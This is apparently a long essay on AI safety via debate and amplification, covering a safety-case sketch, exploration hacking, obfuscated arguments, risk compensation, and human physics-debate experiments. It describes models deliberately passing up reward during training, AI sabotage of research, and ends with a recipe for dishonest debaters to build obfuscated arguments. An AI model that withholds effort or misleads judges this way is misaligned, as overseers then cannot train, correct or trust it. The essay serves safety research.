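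Learning to debate well means reaching an equilibrium, where neither debater could do better by changing its strategy. The company can watch for rewards levelling off, but they would also level off if a debater were holding something back. A model might never try a strong counterargument, to keep people from learning about it, and training cannot reinforce what a model never tries. Researchers call this exploration hacking. Buhl and colleagues want evidence that the model isn't passing up large rewards, but they admit that nobody knows how to get it reliably. One idea is to freeze one debater and keep training its opponent. If the frozen debater still earns about as much, it probably wasn't holding back. But the same system plays both sides, so the opponent could be holding back too.

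The claim that good debating implies honesty is harder to support, because debate is meant for questions where people cannot compare the agent's answers with the truth. So Buhl and colleagues compare debate with a hypothetical procedure, M, which would write out every possible argument and counterargument and have simulated human judges assess every path through the resulting tree. M would take too much computation to run. The company has to show that debate gives nearly the same answers as M, and that M's answers would mostly be true even after small disturbances.

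Obfuscated arguments are the main reason debate might fail to match M. Such an argument contains a flaw that neither debater can find, but that M would expose because it checks everything. Buhl and colleagues hoped that prover-estimator debate, a protocol they had not yet published, would solve this problem.

Several other things could make M itself wrong. People know some truths only from having seen many examples, and no chain of argument will establish those. An argument might also use a word in different senses in different branches. If "safe" means "passed its tests" in one branch and "will not hurt anyone" in another, judges who each see only one branch could approve every step of an invalid argument. Judges also make mistakes. Random mistakes should average out during training, but shared biases will not. The company could test judges on mathematics, where it knows the answers, though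 people who judge mathematics well may still judge other subjects badly.

Finally, M has to be stable, meaning roughly that its conclusions don't change much when the probabilities given to its steps change slightly. Buhl and colleagues had no evidence for this and left its box in their diagram blank. They point out that prover-estimator debate gives no answer to an unstable question, so instability would make the method less useful but not unsafe.

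The company keeps training the agent during use so that it stays honest. It uses debates to assess every answer and action, and regularly updates the model on the results. The company puts the finished paper through a series of separate debates and uses it only if it wins all of them.

Whether the setting can tolerate the remaining errors depends partly on how many there are and how many sabotage requires. Suppose the agent takes 10,000 actions in a run and gets one in a thousand wrong. The company should expect about ten bad actions, and because it cannot tell which errors matter, it assumes that the agent chose all ten to do as much damage as possible. If successful sabotage takes 200 bad actions, the company is probably fine, but if it takes five, the argument fails. The argument could also fail if the agent misleads people with technically true statements, if it interferes with the resets,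 or if separate runs find a way to coordinate. In reply to a comment, one author agreed that this was the weakest part of the sketch.

UK AISI concluded that nobody could yet make a strong case of this kind. It called for protocols that either don't need stability or catch inconsistent definitions, better experiments on debate and on human error, and much more work on exploration hacking. Even a complete case would cover only settings where a few mistakes can do little damage. If one bad action could be catastrophic, continued training would come too late to help.

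### Whether a list of gaps is a conceptual gain

The authors say that writing the sketch clarified their thinking and gave them research ideas. Authors often feel that way about their papers, so what readers did with the sketch is better evidence of its usefulness.

Several readers objected to particular steps. One argued that the requirement about exploration hacking contains most of the difficulty of alignment. For example, an AI might know a password that people could check but that it would almost never find by guessing at random. A complete solution to exploration hacking would have to make the AI reveal the password. More generally, people would need to ensure that the AI tells them anything it knows that they can verify, and the reader did not think this was clearly easier than aligning the AI. Another reader doubted that two superhuman debaters would learn to convey difficult truths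 instead of competing to manipulate the judge, and also doubted that there would be a long enough period in which AI is good enough to help with alignment but not yet far beyond human control.

One of Shimi's signs of confusion was people disagreeing without ever finding the question their disagreement depends on. These readers had found it, so they and the authors could argue about whether exploration hacking is easier to solve than alignment, or whether the useful period exists, instead of whether debate "works". I would count that as a conceptual gain, although everyone involved already knew the subject.

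The objection about passwords also shows the limits of the gain. Dividing a problem into parts makes it easier only if the parts are easier, and one of these parts may be as hard as the whole. The paper answers that researchers no longer have to define a vague idea like scheming, because they can ask the fairly precise question of whether a model is passing up reward. Both sides could be right, since a question can become clearer without becoming easier to answer. That is progress for someone who values deconfusion, but it gives very little to a company that needs a safe system next year.

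Some parts of the sketch would be worth knowing even if nobody ever ran a debate. The schedule for resetting the datacentre would not be one of them, but exploration hacking could affect other kinds of training that reward a model for what it tries. The comparison with M also applies beyond debate. In a forum comment, Irving described debate and amplification as ways of speeding up the evaluation of a large computation. Researchers can then ask separately whether the full computation and slightly disturbed versions of it are safe, and whether training produces one of those versions. If people share a systematic bias, the full computation may be wrong before anyone chooses a protocol, though Irving thinks some protocols could compensate for some biases.

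RESI counts "maps of what is and is not achievable under explicit assumptions" as progress towards safe AI. The sketch states its assumptions but mostly doesn't show which of them anyone can satisfy, so it is still some way from being such a map.

UK AISI does argue that even if developers leave most alignment research to AI, a better understanding of alignment will help people evaluate the solutions the AI proposes. This argument doesn't depend on anyone using debate, and it is close to the argument from deconfusion, but it takes up half a sentence in a long document about using debate. A fair test would be to give reviewers AI-written safety proposals with known flaws and see whether those who had studied the sketch found more of the flaws.

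The comments contain a small example of debate research having influence without being deployed. Wei Dai wrote that the original debate paper had largely inspired an earlier essay on how people do philosophy. Dai now worried that debate would ask judges questions unlike any they had considered, and that people reason slowly about such questions and tend to accept bad arguments. Irving compared the judges' knowledge to Newtonian physics, which is wrong but works over a wide range. Even if the AIs know a better theory that people can't follow, a debater may be able to show that a question is outside the range where the old theory is reliable. The system could then decline to answer.

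Irving admitted that this limits what people can get from the AI, and that the limit could be fatal in a competition where only the better theory wins. The limit matters a great deal to a company choosing a training method, but hardly at all to someone who only wants to know what people can check.

### Resolution's theory of impact

In June 2026, Irving and others launched Resolution, a nonprofit that aims to give people more confidence that a superintelligence will be aligned before anyone trains it. Its first funder is a philanthropic organisation, according to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*. One of Resolution's aims is to prove asymptotic guarantees that a training method will make unsafe behaviour rare enough, given enough training time and data. It wants to prove these guarantees under simplifying assumptions and then bring actual practice as close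 to those assumptions as it can. It doesn't expect to prove them for real neural networks.

Resolution holds debate to a fairly strict standard of usefulness. Its founders write that a method like debate is "useless" if its equilibria are safe but practical training cannot reach them. They also say that no existing nonprofit working on alignment theory has yet affected how developers train the most advanced models.

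Irving has a practical reason for doing theory anyway. He told Reed (2026), a host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, that all the laboratories' evidence comes from models that are not superintelligent, and that he expects something important to change when models pass human level. His example was Sparrow, a DeepMind model from around 2022. It was fairly good at avoiding racist statements when it answered factual questions, but after the team also trained it on poetry, it wrote horrible racist poems. This is only an anecdote about an old model, and Irving accepts that better models may generalise better. But if he is right that something important will change past human level, experiments on today's models cannot settle whether a method will still work, and theory might at least show where to look for failures.

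He also thinks that a well-designed contest could control a very capable player. His example is Lyndon Johnson, who as majority leader of the US Senate could choose when to call a vote. Johnson watched senators come and go and called the vote when enough of his opponents had left the chamber. An equally skilled opponent could have told everyone what he was doing, and they could have changed the rule. That would have required the other senators to understand the trick once it was pointed out. Debate likewise requires a judge who can understand such a trick when it is explained, and an opponent who can find it.

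Eliezer Yudkowsky is much less hopeful. He and Irving debated for 90 minutes at the ILIAD III conference in August 2026, and gustaf transcribed the debate. They discussed Resolution's theory of impact, then scalable oversight in more depth. They began by taking turns stating beliefs that the other might reject, and first brought up their strong disagreement about how hard it is to align superintelligence.

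That disagreement affects what the research could be used for. Debate might become part of a working method if Irving is right, but if Yudkowsky is right, no protocol is likely to be ready in time, and Resolution's most useful result might be a convincing demonstration of why. Resolution's founders say they will look for obstacles as well as solutions, and one of their reasons for staying outside the AI companies is that they "might need to yell". Reed adds in a summary of the interview that a fundamental obstacle could justify slowing down, or ruling out an unsafe way of training models.

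A result like that would be useful even if nobody had deployed debate, which makes the choice between concepts and use less stark, but somebody would still have to act on it. Irving said that fewer than ten people, including company heads and political leaders, could slow AI development if they agreed to. An impossibility theorem that only specialists understand might not persuade any of them.

In *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team*, a member of that team writes that its work, like most AI safety work, is unlikely to be very useful if superintelligence arrives soon. The writer gives higher priority to delaying superintelligence, but still sees value in adding to the knowledge that alignment needs. This view is closer to MIRI's old position than to Irving's case for debate.

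### What laboratories use and plan to use

Reed asked Irving for a rough guess at how OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind plan to deal with a misaligned superintelligence. Irving said all three would combine training the model's character, "some version of scalable oversight" and a lot of monitoring. He described scalable oversight as building environments and training procedures in which models supervise themselves, so that supervision keeps up as they get stronger.

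Irving has worked at two of the three laboratories, so this is good evidence that the general idea has reached them, but not that any of them trains models with debate or amplification. A company would fit his description if one model graded another's answers, with no opponent to challenge the grade and no person splitting up the question. Bodkin and colleagues found no documented case of production use, which is consistent with this. The closest case described so far is DeepSeek's training of a verifier for mathematical proofs.

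In his forum comments, Irving also wrote that many organisations plan to use scalable oversight for automated safety research, the setting the safety case sketch describes. He warned that people love to be optimistic about new safety schemes. If the organisations go ahead with these plans, the list of missing assumptions could serve as a checklist, even for a company that chooses a different protocol.

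Laboratories also fund some conceptual work as insurance. According to OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, the company is giving about £5.6 million to the Alignment Project, a fund for outside research. It wants other people to do "foundational, conceptual, and uncorrelated work" in case alignment methods do not scale as it expects. On that reasoning, a few years without deployment would not show that the money was wasted. But the work would serve as insurance only if the ideas were developed enough for somebody to use them quickly when needed.

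Anthropic's interpretability team studies what happens inside neural networks. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Jack Lindsey (2026) announced in December that the team was shifting from trying to explain networks fully towards safety work that can produce useful results within 18 months. A full explanation had proved difficult, but Anthropic already runs monitors in production based on tools that translate a model's internal activity into text.

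If debate researchers set themselves the same deadline, they would probably prioritize experiments on human judges and ways of detecting exploration hacking over proofs about ideal players. Both could help a company that never runs a debate, because it will still rely on human judgement and train models with reinforcement learning.

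## The objections: too indirect, too hard to refute, too reassuring

People who agree that research has cleared up a confusion can still doubt that it made anyone safer. The clearer concept may never reach the engineers who need it, or it may make developers overconfident. Defenders of the research may also count every possible result as a success. Critics first raised some of these objections against MIRI's work on agents, and those objections apply only partly to debate and amplification.

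### From a concept to a working system

In a 2020 discussion of MIRI's research, Rohin Shah began by describing how people build complicated things in layers. A programmer who writes "x + y" in Python can assume that the computer will add the two numbers, without thinking about how the hardware does it. Other programmers can build on that program, and others on theirs, eventually producing something as complex as a search engine. This works because each layer almost always behaves as predicted. If a theory is only roughly right, each layer built on it inherits the errors and adds more.

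Shah accepted that people can build directly on a rough theory. For example, anyone who knows about natural selection can work out that overusing antibiotics will breed resistant bacteria. Another commenter pointed out that theories of management make companies more productive, and that liberal political theory helped people design governments. Shah agreed, but said these were all "one level above" the theory. MIRI's plan had more levels, because a theory of agency would have to change how people do machine learning, and machine learning would then have to produce a safe and very general AI. Shah thought, with weak confidence, that MIRI's theories would never be precise enough for that.

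Rice and Manheim define a precise theory as one that can scale to two or more levels, and an imprecise theory as one that can scale to at most one. An imprecise theory therefore fails at the second level by definition, so the dispute is about which theories are precise and how many levels they have to support. The paper grew out of a forum post by riceissa (2020), *Plausible cases for HRAD work, and locating the crux* (HRAD stands for highly reliable agent designs). In a comment on that post, David Manheim had questioned the distinction between precise and imprecise theories. He thought the important thing was to know how much accuracy you lose at each step. Economists do better with a model of perfectly rational people than with a more realistic one, because they can at least begin to estimate how wrong the simple model is.

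Debate and amplification start out closer to real systems than MIRI's theories did. Shah was optimistic about rough conceptual work on the safety of machine learning because it directly concerns systems people already build, so one layer may be enough. But giving up on deployment adds layers between the research and those systems. If a laboratory trains a model through debate, a clearer concept can improve the protocol that trains the model. Otherwise, somebody has to notice that the concept applies to a different method and persuade the people in charge of that method, who then have to change it in the right way. Shah's objection is therefore a bigger problem for research that is never deployed than for ordinary debate research.

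Some concepts avoid the problem because people can apply them directly. Soares listed "we could just unplug it" among the confusions people used to have about advanced AI. In a comment on riceissa's post, Shah said that clearing up this confusion was important and great, and that his objection didn't apply because the claim is already about the safety of the systems themselves. Someone reviewing an AI-written safety paper could likewise watch for obfuscated arguments without running a debate.

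Daniel Dewey, who led the Open Philanthropy Project's work on technical AI safety, raised a related doubt in 2017. He agreed with MIRI that existing theories of ideal reasoning were unsatisfying, and that people should be very worried about an advanced AI if they had no description of what it was doing. But he doubted that an elegant theory would provide that description. His main examples were Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of prediction, and AIXI, an ideal agent based on it that no real computer could run. He had found no case where anyone used a complete theory of this kind to predict, explain or fix a problem in a real AI system. An approximation that a computer could run might also lose the properties that made the theory attractive.

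Dewey gave roughly a 20% chance that MIRI's research would significantly help people build aligned AI, assuming it matured and there was little other alignment research. He lowered this to about 10% after allowing for other research.

Soares replied that AIXI had little influence partly because it combined ideas that the field was already using. He thought Claude Shannon, Alan Turing and Thomas Bayes had produced better examples of useful basic theory. He also argued that small mistakes early in a design can make a system very hard to align later. In the early 1970s, the designers of the programming language C chose to mark the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of storing its length, and decades later that choice was still a major source of security holes. A slightly clearer idea of what could go wrong would have been enough for them to choose differently, even without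 a finished theory of computer security.

Eliezer Yudkowsky made a similar point in 2016, in a passage that Rice and Manheim quote. He expected that the techniques usable in a safe AI would have very simple cores and that the complicated parts of the theory would not carry over. He thought the main benefit was posing problems "crisply enough so that people can see they are open".

This is a reasonable answer to the objection, but little evidence supports it. The C example shows how much harm an early mistake can do, but it doesn't show that a clearer concept ever prevented one. The defenders need an example of a developer who was about to make a mistake with an AI system and didn't because of something they had read. Neither Soares nor Yudkowsky gave one.

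Dewey's objection also doesn't simply transfer from MIRI to amplification. The alternative he preferred was to train an AI to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of, and he based his view of it heavily on Christiano's writing. So in 2017 the ideas behind amplification were on the practical side of his comparison. His doubt applies better to theorems about what two perfect debaters could prove to a limited judge, because training produces imperfect debaters and the guarantee may not hold for them.

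### Success whatever happens

*Goalpost for usefulness of HRAD work*, a short wiki page, points out that defenders and critics of MIRI's research used different standards. Defenders cited Turing and Shannon and counted better understanding as progress, while critics asked whether complete theories of reasoning had been useful in AI so far. The page concludes that MIRI had set itself the easier goal. That is acceptable as long as the research could still fail to meet it.

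A 2024 comment comes close to stating a goal that research could not fail to meet. Shah had defended debate research as work towards a specific recipe for safe AI, and had said that his critic's favourite research programmes mostly worked by revealing problems instead. The critic, whom *All of Joe Collman's Comments + Replies* identifies as Joe Collman, found this confusing because he thought they all tried to find problems and solve them where possible. He wrote that the research helps people build safe AI if the problems can be solved, and otherwise contributes to "clarifying that we don't have a solution".

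Collman thought debate would probably do more harm than good, and he wasn't trying to defend it. He expected some programmes to find more fundamental problems than others, so he ranked them on that basis. But without the ranking, his description would justify almost any research on a hard problem.

The deconfusion justification is hard to refute because any result counts as success. Suppose a team spends a year training two models to debate. If judges then get more answers right, the team has built a useful tool. If they get fewer right or the same number, the team has clarified that debate doesn't work or makes no difference. Karl Popper made the same complaint about theories that fit every observation.

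If a team would report success whatever happened, its report is no evidence that the research is producing real understanding. The report is equally likely either way, so a funder who thought there was a 30% chance of real understanding before reading it should still think so afterwards.

A negative result from a good experiment can still teach people something. But a failed experiment can also teach them almost nothing, for instance if the judges had no practice, or if the developer had trained the model to be so honest that it argued badly for false answers. Even if the experiment is well run, a negative result shows only that one protocol failed in one setting. Concluding that there is no solution would require an argument that covers every protocol.

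A defender who wants credit for a failure therefore has to give a reason that identifies the step where the method broke and also applies to methods that nobody has tested yet. Identifying the step lets other people try to repair it or show that the diagnosis is wrong. "The judges found the debates confusing" would not qualify, but exploration hacking would if somebody showed that it had caused the failure, because it identifies a step and isn't specific to debate.

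A defender who gives a general reason why a method failed also predicts that other methods with the same weakness will fail in the same way. If those methods work, the research did not clarify what its defenders said it did.

The 2024 discussion also produced an idea for a test that debate could fail. Collman said he knew of no research that seemed likely to show when debate would fail catastrophically. Fabien Roger, another participant, disagreed. He suggested training AIs to sabotage research projects in fields that resemble alignment, despite the developers' countermeasures. Roger thought debate was probably good enough to control a scheming AI slightly smarter than people, provided that models explore properly in training and no single error does much damage. If the saboteurs kept winning debates in his test, he would have to give up that view or explain what was special about the test.

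Collman also thought it would be useful, "at least for them", for many researchers to look for a principled case for debate and fail to find one. This is a more modest claim than saying that the search would clarify something for the field. If only the researchers learn anything, nobody else has a reason to behave differently.

### Whether the research makes people overconfident

Collman's main worry was that debate would appear to work before it did. Research on debate might remove some ways for AI to fail, but it might also give developers the confidence to take risks they would otherwise avoid. If the research lowers perceived risk much more than real risk, it could do harm overall.

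Shah replied that this sounded like an argument against all alignment work. Some dangerous failures will always remain, so by this reasoning people should leave problems unsolved to build political support for stopping AI development. He added that in most fields, people who worked on safety hardly thought about such effects and still made things safer. He guessed, for example, that nobody had spent much time worrying about reckless drivers when deciding whether to put seat belts in cars.

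Collman agreed about the other fields but thought AI was different. He was worried about the equivalent of car designers and regulators, not drivers. They are used to machines whose builders understand them, but developers can build an AI without understanding it. Car makers can also learn from accidents, while a single failure of a powerful AI might be impossible to recover from.

Shah's seat belt example is weaker than he may have realised. The forum essay *Notes on risk compensation* reports that the economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that drivers had largely offset improvements in car safety by driving more dangerously. But the essay concludes that safety efforts usually have some of the intended effect.

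The essay gives a simple model of when safety work would backfire. Other people do an amount of safety work *S*, and a laboratory then chooses how capable an AI to deploy, *C*. The probability that everyone survives is *e*^(−*C*/*S*), which falls as the AI becomes more capable and rises with more safety work. If everyone survives, the laboratory gets *C* + *k*, where *k* is the value it puts on life without the AI. A catastrophe counts as zero. The laboratory therefore maximises

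*e*^(−*C*/*S*) × (*C* + *k*),

which it does by choosing *C* = *S* − *k*, or by deploying nothing if *S* is less than *k*.

If *k* and *S* are both 1, the laboratory deploys nothing and everyone survives. If *S* rises to 2, the laboratory deploys an AI with a capability of 1, and the chance of survival falls to 61%. If *S* rises to 4, the capability rises to 3 and the chance falls to 47%. More safety work makes everyone less safe here because the laboratory uses it to justify deploying a more capable system. The essay compares this to aircraft. If planes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' first prototypes, hardly anyone would fly and there would be fewer crashes.

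The result changes if the laboratory gains nothing from a capability above 3. Once it reaches that limit, further safety work raises the chance of survival, which is back up to 61% with *S* at 6 and reaches 90% with *S* at 30. So in this model, safety work backfires only while fear of an accident is limiting the laboratory's capability.

This is close to what Shah and Collman disagreed about. Shah thought that if all work on building safe AI stopped, the world would push ahead with capabilities about as fast as before. In the model's terms, developers were already near their limit, so they had little caution left to lose. A commenter on *Notes on risk compensation* made the same point, and added that technical safety work helps different developers reach a common view of the risk. That matters most in a more cautious future, where the greatest danger may come from whichever developer is least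 worried. The essay's author agreed that developers weren't holding back much at the time, but thought this could change once AI offered enormous benefits at a large risk.

Collman was mainly thinking about that more cautious future. He expected disaster unless countries coordinated to an impressive degree, so he cared most about situations where careful people were in charge but could still become overconfident. He also counted failing to push for stronger safety measures among the risks people take when they feel safer. Shah called that an opportunity cost and thought the effect was very weak. He put the chance of a complete ban on research and development of the most advanced AI at under 5%, with or without work on debate.

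By the end, Shah and Collman's disagreement was hardly about debate; it was about whether technical work could reduce the risk without coordination. Shah accepted that if disaster is nearly certain without coordination, a lot of technical work, including debate, looks harmful because it weakens the will to coordinate. But he thought technical work could reduce the risk by itself. Collman gave about a 25% chance that a low-risk way to solve alignment with AI assistants exists without a huge slowdown, and less than 10% that people would find it and carry it out. With 25 years to get things right, he would have been keen on most practical research, including debate. Shah concluded that this was the disagreement he had pointed to in his first reply, and said he probably wouldn't continue because such discussions were rarely useful.

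Shah's charge that the argument condemned most alignment work fairly described Collman's views. In a later discussion, Collman guessed that most technical AI safety work was harmful in expectation and asked researchers to make a clearer case that theirs was not. Richard Ngo, who also took part, thought that mistaken analyses of the likelihood of doom had pushed Collman to another conclusion, that only strategies for gaining power would work.

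The objection that debate research might reassure developers too much is much weaker against research that only aims to clarify. Collman thought it was probably useful to understand how and when debate might fail catastrophically, but probably not useful to show that some version of debate scores higher on a benchmark. He suggested that researchers spend more time looking for the most important failures. Someone who studies debate for its concepts could accept nearly all of this. The objection is a bigger problem for people who hope that laboratories will use debate, because their successes are what might provide that reassurance.

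But clear concepts can also reassure people. As Collman pointed out, people find it easiest to describe the problems they understand best. A list of clearly stated problems can therefore look complete when the worst ones are missing. Researchers may then fix everything on the list without addressing the underlying cause. A safety case with an explicit list of gaps, like the one Buhl and colleagues sketched, could have this effect if a company closed every listed gap and treated the job as finished.

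### Other ways to clear up the same confusions

Research other than debate and amplification also makes people less confused. Ngo made the same objection to MIRI's agenda, and Rice and Manheim report that it extends to fields such as cognitive psychology. In a comment on riceissa's post, Ngo said he was very excited about this kind of conceptual work but wanted it to draw more on cognitive science and less on mathematics and logic.

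The same reply applies to debate. A researcher could test which errors people can catch by giving them flawed reports to review, without debaters, and could investigate what a model knows by studying its internal activity. Defenders of debate research have to show that it would answer these questions better or sooner, or that it raises questions nobody would otherwise have asked.

One reply is that the field should pursue a range of approaches. *Daniel Dewey on MIRI's Highly Reliable Agent Design Work*, a forum discussion, quotes a 2017 blog post on the "portfolio approach" to AI safety, which argues that MIRI's research was worthwhile because it relied on a combination of assumptions that no other group was exploring. Dewey held a similar view. He gave the research only a 10% chance of being very helpful, but other funders were likely to neglect it, so he wanted to support some of it and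 thought MIRI was about the right size.

The argument for spreading bets supports debate research less than it supported MIRI's work. Google DeepMind and UK AISI both work on debate, and Resolution has a $160 million grant, so one more researcher adds less variety than they would in a neglected area. The argument also justifies only having some debate research and doesn't determine how much.

Whether theoretical work is a better use of time than more direct work depends heavily on how likely other people are to act on the results, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose a team could spend a year on the theory of debate, with a 40% chance of clearing up an important confusion. The benefit is 100 units if a developer then acts on the clearer concept, which requires the developer to hear about it, understand that it applies to their own system, and change a decision because of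 it. The team could instead spend the year on a better test for human reviewers. The test has a 50% chance of working, and if it works, there is a 60% chance that a laboratory would use it, for a benefit of 20 units. The expected benefit of the test is therefore 0.5 × 0.6 × 20 = 6 units. The expected benefit of the theory is 0.4 × 100 = 40 units multiplied by the probability that a developer acts on it, so the theory is the better choice only if that probability is above 15%.

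Suppose also that a concept, once clarified, has a 10% chance of making somebody overconfident, at a cost of 40 units. The expected cost is 0.4 × 0.1 × 40 = 1.6 units. If each of the three steps is equally likely, given that the previous one happened, the theory is worth the following:

| Chance of each step | Chance of all three | Value of the theory | Value after the cost of overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
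| 40% | 6% | 2.6 | 1.0 |
| 50% | 13% | 5.0 | 3.4 |
| 60% | 22% | 8.6 | 7.0 |
| 70% | 34% | 13.7 | 12.1 |

The team should work on the test for reviewers if each step has a 50% chance of succeeding, but on the theory if that chance is 60%, even after allowing for overconfidence. Nobody can estimate these chances to within ten percentage points, so reasonable people could agree about the quality of the research and still disagree about whether to fund it.

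In the same calculation, before subtracting the harm from overconfidence, raising the chance of each step from 50% to 60% increases the theory's value as much as raising the chance of clearing up the confusion from 40% to 69%. On these numbers, a team that already has a useful concept might do more good by explaining it to the engineers who need it than by proving another theorem.

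## What debate research learned about arguments too large to check

The confusion that debate research has most plausibly cleared up is about very large arguments. Between 2018 and 2020, researchers hoped that debate could show whether to trust an argument too long to read in a lifetime, as long as a person could understand every step. By the end of 2020, two of these researchers had given up that hope and could explain what was wrong with it.

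### Why large arguments seemed manageable

The hope came from complexity theory. *AI safety via debate* replaces the human judge with a computer program that runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Computer scientists use this as a rough definition of "practical". If the time doubled with every extra digit, a question a few hundred digits long would take longer than the age of the universe to answer.

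If a single AI gives the judge an answer with evidence the judge can check directly, the judge can settle the problems in a class called NP. A very large Sudoku puzzle is an example, because it may be extremely hard to solve but a completed grid is easy to check.

Debate goes further, to a class called PSPACE, which contains every problem a computer could solve with a practical amount of memory, however long it took. One example is counting the primes below some huge number. Barnes, Christiano and colleagues give a version in *Writeup* that is small enough to follow by hand. Bob claims there are nine primes up to 20, while Alice, who is honest, says there are eight. Bob supports his total by claiming that five of them are 10 or less. Alice knows there are only four, so she attacks that claim. Bob then has to claim there are two primes between 5 and 10, and the judge can see that 7 is the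 only one.

Each round roughly halves the range, so a debate about all the numbers with up to 100 binary digits takes about 100 rounds, although there are more than 10^30 such numbers. The judge only has to do some addition and test a single number at the end. But Alice needs the correct count for each half in every round to know which half Bob lied about. The proof assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power, so she can always compute these counts.

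A later rule called cross-examination extends debate from PSPACE to NEXP, a class that includes questions whose answers have exponentially long proofs. With this rule, two perfect debaters could settle a question in a conversation short enough for the judge to read, even if the full argument for the right answer is enormous, as long as the judge could follow each step.

The hope behind debate was that a trained model might learn to represent a problem cleverly enough to solve it, even where a person would need an exponentially long argument. In a debate, the model would spell out only the few parts that the judge needed to see. Nobody expected real AI systems to be perfect debaters. *AI safety via debate* describes its results as analogies, and lists the debaters' unlimited computing power among the things that a better theory should change.

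The same paper describes a hypothetical debate about a mathematical proof thousands of pages long. Alice says the proof is wrong and the first mistake is Lemma 23.8 on page 1729. The debate then narrows to one inference, which the judge can check without understanding most of the words in it. The paper raises the questions of whether judges could do this and whether one agent could slip a hidden flaw past the other. But Alice has to say at the start where the first mistake is, which an honest critic could do only after finding it.

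### Debates about physics

Researchers at OpenAI tried the game on people in the second half of 2019. Two people who knew physics well stood in for the AI systems. One defended the right answer honestly and the other defended a clearly worse one, while a judge who knew less physics tried to work out which was which. The team settled on questions from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short problems that need careful thought but little calculation. In one of them, an ice cube with a large air bubble inside it floats in water, and the question is whether the water level rises, falls or stays the same when the ice melts. (It stays the same, because floating ice displaces its own weight of water and the air weighs almost nothing.)

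At first, the debaters exchanged free-text messages of up to 350 characters, and the team planned to have online workers judge the transcripts. Such workers tended to rush, so the team found better judges. But even very smart and motivated judges who spent about an hour on a debate could not reliably pick the honest side. The team then aimed for judges to be right more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes. It gave up on statistical comparisons for the time being and worked more like someone testing a board game, running debates, working out how the liar was winning and changing the rules.

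One early problem was evasion. If Alice asked an awkward question, Bob could pretend not to understand it, ask his own, or return to the strongest part of his case. To prevent this, the team replaced free conversation with rounds. In each round, both debaters make a few short claims and object to each other's, and one disputed claim becomes the subject of the next round. The last claim should be very narrow, and the judge's view of it decides the whole debate.

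Debating in rounds made it easier to mislead by implication. Bob could make several true claims that together suggested something false, which left Alice with no false claim to attack. The team therefore let debaters also argue about which answer the claims support.

Ambiguity was harder to deal with. In a debate about an iceberg with air inside it, Bob, the dishonest debater, argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement increases, so the water spills over. But "the iceberg" can mean the ice alone or the ice together with the air. More of the ice is under water once the air has gone, but the whole iceberg displaces no more water than before. Bob could say he meant the ice if Alice denied that the displacement increased, and the whole iceberg if she denied that the water would spill. Alice had only 250 characters to explain this trick, and in practice her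 explanations didn't work reliably.

Cross-examination addresses the problem of debaters shifting what their earlier statements mean. With AI debaters, one can save a copy of Bob each time he makes a statement, and Alice can later ask the copies what he meant. The copies don't know which part of the argument she wants to attack, so they can't pick the convenient meaning. If they answer consistently, Alice attacks whichever step is false under that meaning. If they don't, she shows the judge the contradiction. People can't be copied, so the human debaters went back to an earlier point in the debate whenever an answer surprised the other side. Cross-examination also raises the theoretical limit on what debate can decide to NEXP, because it effectively commits Bob to every detail of an argument far too long to write down.

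Other rules dealt with stalling and false confidence. A debater who chooses the subject of the next round gives up a small part of their score. Barnes explained to Filan that an honest debater can accept this loss because she knows where the mistake is and will regain the points when she reaches it. A dishonest debater will never find a mistake in an honest argument, so he only loses points. The team also stopped simply counting wins when debaters gave probabilities. If something is 98% likely, and Alice says 98% while Bob says 99.99%, Bob will look more accurate 98% of the time. Under the new scoring, he loses so many points in the remaining 2% that Alice does better on average.

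Most of these repairs rely on Alice knowing what is wrong with Bob's argument, and the team found no fix for the cases where she doesn't.

### When neither debater can find the flaw

An early case came up when Barnes was playing both sides of a debate about how far water would squirt from two pipes. Barnes believed that without friction the distances had to be equal, because otherwise one could build a perpetual motion machine. But an argument from Bernoulli's principle, which relates a fluid's speed to its pressure, implied that one pipe would squirt further. Barnes was fairly sure this argument was wrong but could not find the mistake.

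Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* (December 2020) called such cases obfuscated arguments. It illustrated the idea with RSA-2048, a 617-digit product of two unknown primes. A computer can show that a number isn't prime without finding its factors. For example, dividing 2^(*p*−1) by an odd prime *p* always leaves a remainder of 1. Dividing 2^14 by 15 leaves a remainder of 4, which shows that 15 isn't prime without revealing its factors, 3 and 5.

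Suppose Alice says, correctly, that RSA-2048 is not prime. She supports this with a test of this kind and a proof that the test is reliable. Bob says that RSA-2048 is prime. If he were wrong, the smaller of its two factors would have to be below its square root, so he picks a number *X* in that range and makes two claims, which are a slightly tidied version of the original example:

1. RSA-2048 has no prime factor up to *X*.
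2. RSA-2048 has no prime factor between *X* and its square root.

Alice knows that exactly one of these claims is false, but she doesn't know which one. If she could always tell, she could factor the number by splitting the range until only the factor was left. She can only guess, and Bob then splits the part she chose in the same way. After ten splits, she has one chance in 1,024 of still being in the part that contains the factor, and it would take about a thousand splits to get down to a single number.

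Bob can also turn Alice's complaint against her by saying that her proof contains a mistake somewhere, although he can't say where. The judge now has two long arguments and the same complaint about each. Every step the judge checks in Alice's argument is correct, and almost every step in Bob's is correct too.

The trick works only against debaters who can't compute the answer. *RSA-896* (Weis, 2026) gives the factors of a 270-digit number from the same series, found with Claude's help, so Alice could now defeat the same argument about that number by reading them out. Nobody has publicly shown that they can factor RSA-2048, although *BSI Reviews Unproven RSA-2048 Cracking Claim* (Paganini, 2026) reported that Germany's cybersecurity agency was reviewing a claim that somebody had.

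Barnes and Christiano did not think that this particular argument would defeat debate. Alice might persuade the judge that a mistake in her fairly short proof would be much easier to find than the factors of a 617-digit number. Bob's failure to find a mistake would then count against him, while her failure to find the factors would not count against her. They were more worried about arguments where the honest side can't offer any such explanation, and they gave a general recipe for building them:

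1. Start with the answer you have to defend, whether or not it is true.
2. Pick a related claim that is probably true if your answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if it is wrong. It should sound like something an honest debater would say, and be substantial enough to support your answer if you were allowed to assume it.
3. Argue that this claim is true and that it implies your answer.
4. Defend those two statements in the same way, and keep going.

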